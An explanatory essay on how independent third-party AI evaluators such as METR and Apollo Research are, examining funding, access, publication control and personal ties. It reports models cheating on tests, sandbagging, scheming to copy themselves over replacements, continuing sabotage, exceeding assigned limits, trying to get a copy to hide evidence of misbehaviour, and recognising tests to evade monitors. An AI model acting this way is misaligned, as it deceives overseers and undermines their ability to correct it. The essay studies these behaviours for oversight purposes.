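# Third-party AI evaluation organizations and the problem of independence

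## What outside evaluators do and what independence means

In third-party AI evaluation, outside organizations test advanced AI models and check the safety claims of the companies that build them. These companies, called frontier developers, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others with the most capable general models. They run most safety tests themselves and publish the results in a system card, a document released with each major model. Since 2023, some have also let outside organizations test models before release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation, and they consider the findings when deciding how to release a model. The outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to do this work, and some also take the developer's money. The problem of independence is how far anyone can then rely on their judgment.

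A fairly ordinary case comes from June 2026, when Anthropic was about to release a new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, with more safeguards, for everyone else. The company had to determine, among other things, whether the model could automate AI research, a threshold in its safety policy. It gave a pre-release snapshot to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit, which tested the snapshot on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The excerpt from METR's findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) takes up about one page out of more than 300.

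METR found that Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of its predecessor and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR did not have enough hard tasks to find the limit of the model's abilities. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and that a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. In the executive summary, Anthropic wrote only that METR's testing was consistent with the company's own conclusion, which is accurate but omits how tentative METR was. Anthropic also wrote that its conclusion rests on its staff's experience of working with the model and its own measures of how fast its research is moving,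 both of which are internal.

### From access to report

The materials a developer provides affect what an evaluator can find out. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and answers to a questionnaire. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a question about pathogens that it could answer. The chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, can expose sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has given several outside groups access to the chain of thought for this reason.

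The evaluator then needs tasks that stand in for the danger, and these are hard to build. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the frontier developers' industry body, gives the example of "capture the flag" hacking exercises, which may measure real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. If tasks are too easy, the evaluator can no longer use them to distinguish between strong models, which is roughly the problem METR had with Mythos 5.

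A low score can also mean that the tester did not bring out the model's full ability. Trying to do so is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, better tools or extra training. In Anthropic's in-house tests, Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on two tests of the ability to evade monitoring. When staff optimized the prompts automatically, or trained the model further on its own successful attempts, it came close to the score that Mythos Preview had reached without such help. An outside team with little time and no means of retraining the model will struggle to do the same, so its low scores deserve less trust than its high ones.

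How an evaluator interprets its data can affect the result more than all the earlier steps. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up. In one task, it concealed code in its interim submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave a horizon of more than 270 hours, beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

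METR treated none of these numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. With Mythos 5, a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic similarly supported METR's assessment. In both cases METR based its judgment partly on the developer's own data, which is reasonable but makes the judgment less independent than it looks.

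The last step is the report, which the evaluator sometimes publishes itself, often after the developer has reviewed it. In other cases, the public sees only what the developer puts in the system card. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can steer attention by choosing who gets access and which results to feature, and that alarming results may suit them because a frightening model also seems impressive. This argument is about incentives, and the Mythos 5 system card does not show Anthropic acting on them, since the company printed METR's caveats in the body of the document.

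### Tests, reviews and audits

METR used those 38 tasks to test capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. Evaluators also test behaviour, or what a model tends to do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a behaviour test on Mythos 5. It gave the model a record of a task in which the model appeared to have already begun undermining a piece of research, then watched whether it continued. Mythos 5 continued more often than earlier Claude models had. Anthropic did not regard this as actively dangerous, because the testers, not the model, had supplied the first steps. The institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, in a minority of cases the model took actions outside its assignment, including simulated supply-chain attacks, even when the testers had spelled out the limits.

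Behaviour is harder to test than capability because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such incidents, but it worried that a later model might look cleaner because it had learned to evade the monitors. METR wrote that ordinary pre-deployment testing cannot rule this out, since doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

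Some outside evaluators review the developer's written argument for flaws without doing any testing. METR published two such reviews in the spring of 2026, one of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and one of a section on automated research in the company's February risk report. The Frontier Model Forum lists common faults that reviewers look for, such as circular arguments and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. It also concedes the method's main weakness, that reviewers can read how safeguards are meant to work but cannot see how well they work in practice.

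Outsiders can review some work that they can't test themselves. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate the worst that someone else might do. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat that. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders to criticize the method over several weeks, changed parts of it in response, and published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions.

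An audit covers a company and its practices, while an evaluation may cover one model for a few weeks. The auditor checks the company's claims against a standard that exists independently of both sides, and owes a duty to the public as well as to the client. Very little of the outside work in system cards meets that description. METR warned readers that its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation was not formal oversight that the public could rely on, and the Frontier Model Forum leaves auditing out of its report. Some of the work the Forum does include is closer to consulting. Under "supplementation," it describes outside experts who design tests for the developer's internal use. This may well improve the developer's work, but it gives the public no second opinion.

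### Who does the work

Outside evaluators fall into a few kinds. Nonprofits such as METR rely on donations. Commercial evaluators such as Apollo Research sell their work. Apollo tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. Domain specialists have expertise in a particular danger. SecureBio, for example, has a test of practical virology knowledge. Benchmark makers build standard tests for comparing models. Epoch AI, a benchmark maker, also does paid work for partners and promises to disclose any industry sponsorship. Government institutes test models on behalf of states. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

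The best count so far of how much testing outsiders do comes from a 2026 study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to whoever ran it and whoever funded that evaluator. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, developers ran 68% in-house and outsiders ran the remaining 166 or so. The same few outside evaluators appeared across multiple developers' system cards, and some had funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The money for outside work came from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was significantly more concentrated than if funders had been allocated by chance.

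The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses private tests that never reached a system card and payments that neither side mentioned. The missing tests would make outside evaluation look less extensive than it is, while the missing payments would make it look less dependent. A count also gives a quick probe the same weight as a month of work. The 68% is still unsurprising, since Anthropic wrote that it had run the majority of evaluations of Mythos 5 itself.

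System cards are also only one source of information about evaluations, and they emphasize catastrophic risks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examines subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, using 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources. Developers' own reporting on those subjects was sparse and often superficial, so readers have to rely mostly on outside evaluators, many of whom system cards never mention.

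### Five questions about independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and results, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. It adds two practical conditions. The evaluator must be able to run and repeat its tests, and it must last long enough to keep assessing new models. An organization can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. For example, it might be free to publish whatever it likes but depend on computing credits that a company could withdraw at short notice.

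The independence of a frontier AI evaluator can mostly be assessed with five questions: who pays, who grants access, who controls publication, who knows whom, and who can compel cooperation.

The most familiar question about independence is who pays the evaluator. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline it. The company says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct financial pressure to report favorable results, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract.

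An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access to its models. The page for METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations and labels 12 of them "partnership". The other three had no company involvement, and all concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Evaluators can ordinarily test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic only with the developer's consent. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing and model access they relied on, were at most partially independent. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes running tests without anyone else's approval. Their concern about self-censorship does not depend on that definition. They worry that researchers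 who need a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could end their access, even if no one asks them to.

Whoever controls publication decides whether the public hears about a finding. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require assessors to get written approval before they publish their work. Personal and professional ties are harder to identify because contracts don't list friendships or former jobs, but they matter in a field this small. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises that its reports will disclose any conflicts it could not resolve.

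One question is who, if anyone, can force a developer to open its systems, answer a question or hold back a model. An evaluator working by invitation has no such power. In the forum post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that any growth in its auditing work would depend partly on whether governments would mandate access and whether companies were keen to provide it.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was more independent in payment than in publication. METR accepted no compensation, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before it appeared. METR described an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and reported that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result of the review. But it also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion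 about risk that depended on non-public information. No company was involved in METR's June 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen. This meant no company could delay the text, but none gave METR access or the kind of internal information it used to make sense of GPT-5.6 Sol.

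## METR: funded by donations, supplied by the companies

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works to keep AI systems in line with human intentions. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a separate nonprofit under its present name. METR then listed two company partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2024 Emma Abele moved from president to executive director and Beth Barnes became head of research. By September 2026 the president was Chris Painter, who gave the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents. METR is still small, with 25 technical staff and seven operations staff listed on its website, plus leadership and policy teams.

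For most of this time METR measured what AI agents could do, agents being models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The company supplied the model and METR supplied the tasks. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before release was inadequate for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

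METR then began to examine companies as well as models. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic showed METR drafts of the report with and without redactions. The next month, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced regular assessments of whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems.

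The first of these, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested the most capable models the companies were using internally, and the companies described how their staff used these models. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to get past the company's monitors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a company at regular intervals is a much more promising way to study misalignment than assessing a single model when it is released.

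That seems right, since companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. But it makes METR more dependent on the companies, because only they can give it access to internal models, monitoring systems and the people who run them.

### Where the money comes from

METR is funded mostly by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a program at the nonprofit TED that pools money from philanthropists. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the program raised about $38 million for Canary, METR's joint project with the policy research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

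In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious money. In November 2025 it had written that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Even if it grows fast, METR is unlikely to need money from AI developers soon.

Other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, the EU body responsible for general-purpose models, on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

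METR has become stricter about money from people who work at AI companies. In an undated fundraising post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, provided that such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation that an employee of a frontier developer makes or directs.

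Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, allows such gifts, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* requires it to publish their share of its revenue. In 2025 Anthropic employees supplied 32% and OpenAI employees 6%. METR's ban removes a conflict that Transluce only discloses, but METR's list of supporters doesn't show how much each gave. METR may also keep some other details private. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR's staff sort information on subjects including funding and relationships with developers into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed.

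The ban could soon cost METR a lot of money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a surge in donations that has not happened yet. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.

Some of that could still reach METR indirectly. An employee would break METR's rule, as worded, by telling a foundation to pass a gift on to METR, but might not break it by giving to a general fund whose managers later choose METR, because nobody at the company directed the grant. METR already takes money from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, so the second case could easily arise.

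### Equity, recusal and the conflict policy

METR's conflict of interest policy commits it to disclose conflicts and to reduce them where it can. METR also fills in a checklist from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and the evaluator must publish a conflict policy and disclose potential conflicts, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

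Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 checklist leaves wide gaps. It includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman also imagines a company founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluator that tests the company. No specific question on the checklist would reveal the sister's shares. Evaluators also don't have to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

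Two of Bak-Coleman's real examples come from METR. In the first, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the earlier job is not on the report's checklist. In the second, an evaluator on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but its checklist still had "No" for simultaneous employment, which was literally correct.

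The job talks are the more serious conflict, because a future employer has more to offer an evaluator than a former one. Disclosure also helps less here than it would in a medical journal, where a reader who distrusts an author can usually check the data. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust the evaluators' judgment, and the job talks give them a reason to doubt the judgment of one evaluator.

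METR could borrow conflict-of-interest rules from scientific journals and medical associations. As Bak-Coleman points out, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology let panelists with relevant ties to a company join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluator discussing a job with an AI company could explain technical points to colleagues and leave the conclusions to them. Partial recusal would disrupt a small organization less than removing the person altogether.

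### Free tokens

AI companies charge outside users by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. METR has received model access and free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It describes the tokens as significant and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

The case for counting these tokens as payment is that they save METR money it would otherwise have to spend, as a cash gift would, and that the company can stop supplying them. OpenAI counts such credits as compensation. Barnes did not dispute the conflict. The fundraising post gave free model access as an example of METR's "conflicting incentives", and added that several companies provide it continuously, even when METR is not evaluating anything for them.

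Free tokens for testing are hard to object to, because METR has to run a developer's model to test it, and if it paid the developer for each test, the developer would profit from being evaluated. But free tokens that METR's engineers use for everyday programming are closer to a general subsidy, since METR would need some AI tool for that work whether or not it was evaluating the company.

METR's funding page doesn't give a dollar value for the tokens, so an outsider cannot tell whether losing them would be a nuisance or would force METR to drop research. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably pay for its ordinary use of public models, but it could not buy access to unreleased models because developers do not sell it.

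### The disputed money trail

Some critics argue that METR's donations ultimately depend on Anthropic's share price. Bass (2026) claimed on X that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, holds Anthropic stock that grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass argued that Good Ventures funds the organizations that fund METR, so METR cannot afford to let Anthropic fail and is in effect on Anthropic's payroll.

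Several links in this chain have some documentation. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a secondary source, reports that the couple moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. The couple also provides most of the budget of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Open Philanthropy recorded a $2.5 million gift to RAND for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. RAND's *Canary* states that RAND's discretionary funds, in addition to the Audacious money, support research related to its joint project with METR. Open Philanthropy also appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022, when METR was still a team there.

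The flow of money from RAND to METR is inferred. Matheny assigned the $2.5 million to two initiatives, one of them in technology policy training. RAND's discretionary funds go to "related research activities", which need not include any payment to METR. METR's list of supporters does not name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, although it mentions "many others". None of these records shows money from the Anthropic stake reaching METR.

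The connection is much more direct for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that worked with METR on two investigations of OpenAI. One examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The other was a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* identifies Coefficient Giving as Redwood's funder. So Moskovitz's philanthropy has funded METR's partner in these investigations, whether or not it has funded METR itself.

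Even if every link held, "payroll" would be the wrong word, because an employer can stop an employee's pay, but Anthropic does not decide whom Good Ventures supports. METR would depend on Anthropic's stock staying valuable, which is a weaker pressure than depending on Anthropic's approval. It could still matter if METR ever found something serious enough to threaten the company's value, which is when people most want an evaluator to be independent.

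### Marriages, offices and jobs

The personal ties are easier to establish because METR has acknowledged many of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR noted that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff.

METR's *Holden Karnofsky* records that Karnofsky, who was an unpaid adviser to METR, had co-founded and run Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. It also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. METR no longer lists him as an adviser, and an unpaid adviser may have had little influence on any particular report. Still, his ties are better documented than METR's funding.

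*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reported that one of the lead outside investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and official who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. On that timeline, the investigator was not examining the company while their spouse sat on its foundation's board. But the timeline does not rule out that Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the position, which would have been a conflict much like the job talks with Anthropic.

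People also move between METR and the developers. Cunningham came from OpenAI, and Axios reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Former employees know which internal records exist and which questions to ask, and METR could hardly learn this another way. But they may also be judging the work of former colleagues.

METR recruits from this group because it needs people who follow frontier safety research closely, according to Barnes's fundraising post. Companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. Many of these people could work at a frontier developer instead, so METR has to compete with what Barnes called "skyrocketing" pay. METR's staff therefore have well-paid alternatives at the companies they evaluate, even if they never apply for a job there.

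### The case against METR as a check on Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give employee-like access to a team of outside evaluators, and named METR as an example. The evaluators would work inside the company, verify that it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan at once.

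Gyges replied the same month that METR cannot do this job because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. Gyges argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight, and that if Amodei sincerely believes the comparison with bank supervisors, something has gone badly wrong in how Anthropic makes or explains its policy.

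Gyges praises METR's candor about its close ties but thinks the disclosure understates the problem, and compares METR to a financial auditor. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and under similar rules METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. The comparison is fair with regard to the ties, but it is harder to apply to a field that has no large profession to supply a replacement.

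AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Some White House officials and AI executives still consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. METR is not the only choice, since Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but skill in biosecurity or consulting does not replace METR's experience with loss-of-control risks.

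The field's small size explains why METR as a whole has ties to developers, but it is a much weaker reason for assigning someone with ties to a developer to assess that developer. METR could keep its former OpenAI staff and still have someone else lead an assessment of OpenAI. With 25 technical staff this would sometimes be awkward, though the new funding should make it easier.

The ties have not stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July 2026, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. This is some evidence that METR does not simply defer to Anthropic, but weaker evidence about subtler effects, such as which questions friends and former colleagues think to ask.

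Gyges's point about staffing has held up fairly well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees are working inside Anthropic, using its equipment and workspace. A team of six can investigate chosen questions in depth, since METR's earlier three-week test of Anthropic's monitors needed only one person. But it can hardly verify all of the company's safety practices and training processes, which is closer to what Amodei proposed. More donations can enlarge the team only if METR can find suitable people and Anthropic will admit them.

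METR largely agrees with Gyges about authority. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had never meant to present itself as an auditor or as a real check on the companies. METR wrote this about its early pilots, before it had staff inside Anthropic. Greater access since then lets METR learn more, but unlike a bank supervisor, who represents a regulator with legal powers, METR still needs the companies' permission.

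Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing." Companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Even an evaluator with no ties at all would face these problems. METR's staff have to use much more of their own judgment than a financial auditor, who can apply accounting rules that the client did not write, so it matters more whom they know and where they might work next.

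Shutting METR out would now have some consequences for Anthropic, because it has publicly promised access to outside evaluators and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But as Anthropic describes it, the pledge is only to have evaluators, so the company could replace METR with a more agreeable one and still say it had kept its word.

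## Apollo Research and evaluation as paid work

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests whether AI models scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Unlike METR, which turns down developers' money, Apollo wants the companies that commission its tests to pay a fair market price. It is now a for-profit company with investors and a commercial product.

A model is scheming if it gets a sum wrong on purpose so that its developers won't retrain it, but not if it simply makes a mistake. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the topic to whether models ever try to subvert their own alignment and control mechanisms or those of their successors.

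### The 2024 study

Apollo published its best-known study, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, in December 2024. Alexander Meinke, now Apollo's head of research, led it. "In-context" means the model found both its goal and its reason to scheme in the text it read during the test.

The researchers gave each model a task, some files and some tools, and usually told it to achieve a particular goal at all costs. While reading the files, the model would find that its developers wanted something else. In one scenario, a model with the goal of spreading renewable energy came across a plan to replace it with a model that would put profit first. It also found what looked like a way to copy itself over its replacement.

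Five of the six models schemed in at least one scenario: OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o did not. In one test, the files included a warning that a score above 50% in arithmetic would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% of the problems right with this warning, compared with 99% when it had a reason to do well. Once o1 had schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions.

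All of these models are now well out of date. The scenarios were also artificial, since they placed the incriminating documents where the model would find them and included an instruction to put one goal above everything else. So the study was good evidence that models could work out a deception for themselves, but much weaker evidence about how often they would do it in ordinary use.

### Testing before release

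Apollo tested o1 before its release in 2024, and by 2025 it was running evaluations for all the major developers, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. Until recently, outside testers often got the final version of a model shortly before the public did. Apollo puts the model through scenarios in which it could deceive someone, then looks for covert actions in the record of what it did. Where the developer allows it, Apollo also reads the chain of thought. Apollo published its own report on o1 after OpenAI reviewed the text.

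The main difficulty now is evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) pointed out in May that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark had all speculated during tests that they were being tested. A model may therefore do well only because it suspected a test. Bad results can be ambiguous too, since a model might play along with an implausible scenario as if it were a game.

Testers can separately examine the transcripts in which a model mentions being tested, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing their suspicion, which would make the problem worse as the tests become more important.

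In its founding announcement, Apollo Research predicted that sufficiently capable models would fool all behavioural tests, and promised to make it widely known if its own tools proved inadequate. It has more or less kept that promise. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026), Apollo's chief executive, described warning in his testimony that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading.

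In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research made evaluations its second priority, behind what it calls the "Science of Scheming", the study of how scheming might arise as developers scale up training. It put this study first because, it argued, tests of today's models cannot predict how the next ones will behave.

Apollo deserves credit for publicly doubting the value of a service it sells, though these doubts also help it sell a bigger one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to work inside developers throughout training, which would presumably mean longer and more expensive contracts for evaluators such as Apollo. The argument may well be right, and METR, which does not charge developers, has reached similar conclusions.

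### From sponsored project to company

Apollo began with eight researchers and engineers. It was not yet a separate legal organization. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, was its fiscal sponsor, housing the project legally and receiving donations for it. Apollo had enough money to start but was $1.4 million short for its first year. It paid less than competitive salaries and could not hire until it closed the gap.

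Apollo's founders were already considering a for-profit structure. They named auditing, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and interpretability tools as possible sources of income, but said they were "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives of this path." They wrote that philanthropic or public money would ideally pay for everything.

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its main reason was that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it.

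The change was consistent with the founding plan, since Apollo had always left this option open and says it told its donors so. The 2023 worry about incentives still applies, and Apollo now has to manage it rather than avoid it.

An outside firm valued the intellectual property from the research Apollo had done with charitable money, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Without such a payment, donors would in effect have subsidized the new investors. The venture firm 50Y led the first investment round, which Apollo raised to build its products. Philanthropy still funds part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

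The new company also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to be a researcher at OpenAI and has publicly criticized it. The board had three seats when Apollo announced this, so the other two directors could outvote him, and Apollo did not mention a veto. Unlike most critics of evaluators, Kokotajlo can still raise objections from inside and find out about problems early.

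Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the company's rules on conflicts of interest. Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its research. Outside its evaluation contracts, it does not accept grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company may not take part in evaluating it.

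This last rule is stronger than a promise to disclose conflicts. But Apollo has published only some details of its policy, and they don't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers a spouse's shares or talks about a job, the kinds of ties critics have found at METR.

### A product beside the evaluations

Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents to catch dangerous behaviour before it causes an incident. Apollo planned to offer its products first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, and later to a broader market. The first group could include the developers whose models Apollo evaluates.

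If a developer bought Watcher, Apollo could lose a software contract as well as the next evaluation if its findings were unwelcome. The contract might be worth more, because a customer can pay for monitoring all year, while an evaluation ends. Apollo's ban on outside grants and investments does not obviously help, because a software sale is neither.

Apollo might also end up evaluating its own product. One claim it wants to test at developers is that they would detect a model's subversive reasoning. If a developer relied on Watcher for this, Apollo would have to fault its own product to report that the safeguards had failed.

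Selling to the developers' customers creates a different bias. A business is more likely to buy a monitor if it believes its coding agents might scheme, so alarming findings could increase sales. The wish to keep a developer happy encourages milder ones, but the two biases do not necessarily cancel out, because Apollo might be tempted to describe scheming in general as alarming while going easy on a particular client.

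Income from many ordinary businesses would also make Apollo less dependent on a handful of developers. If those businesses agreed to share their data, Apollo could learn how agents behave in real use without asking a developer's permission.

Apollo says that a separate part of the organization builds the product, which should keep sales staff away from individual evaluations. The separation does not extend to leadership, since Apollo's team page lists Hobbhahn under both leadership and "Monitoring & Product". A rule against evaluating any developer that buys Watcher would be a much stronger safeguard, though Apollo might lose its best customers.

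### Research with the companies it tests

Apollo also does research jointly with OpenAI. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) tested a method in which OpenAI taught its models written rules against covert behaviour and trained them to reason about those rules before acting. Covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models were also more likely to recognize that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, so the real improvement was probably smaller than the measured one.

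Later joint work studied how awareness of oversight changes models' behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes a study showing that, during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users or OpenAI's leaders say they want.

Apollo probably couldn't have done this work alone, because it needed models from different stages of OpenAI's training. Both organizations also published findings that were awkward for OpenAI. But Apollo's researchers share credit with people whose work they may later have to judge. A researcher who has spent months helping to test a training method may be slower to conclude that it doesn't work, even if nobody has paid for a particular result.

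In November 2026, Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts at subversion during training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI is Apollo's research partner and host, and probably also its client, since Apollo generally asks for market-rate payment.

### What the developer buys

The developer usually chooses the evaluator, and the two agree on what to test, which version of the model to use and how long the work will take. Even an honest evaluator can produce a misleadingly narrow result if the developer paid for only two weeks of work on one danger.

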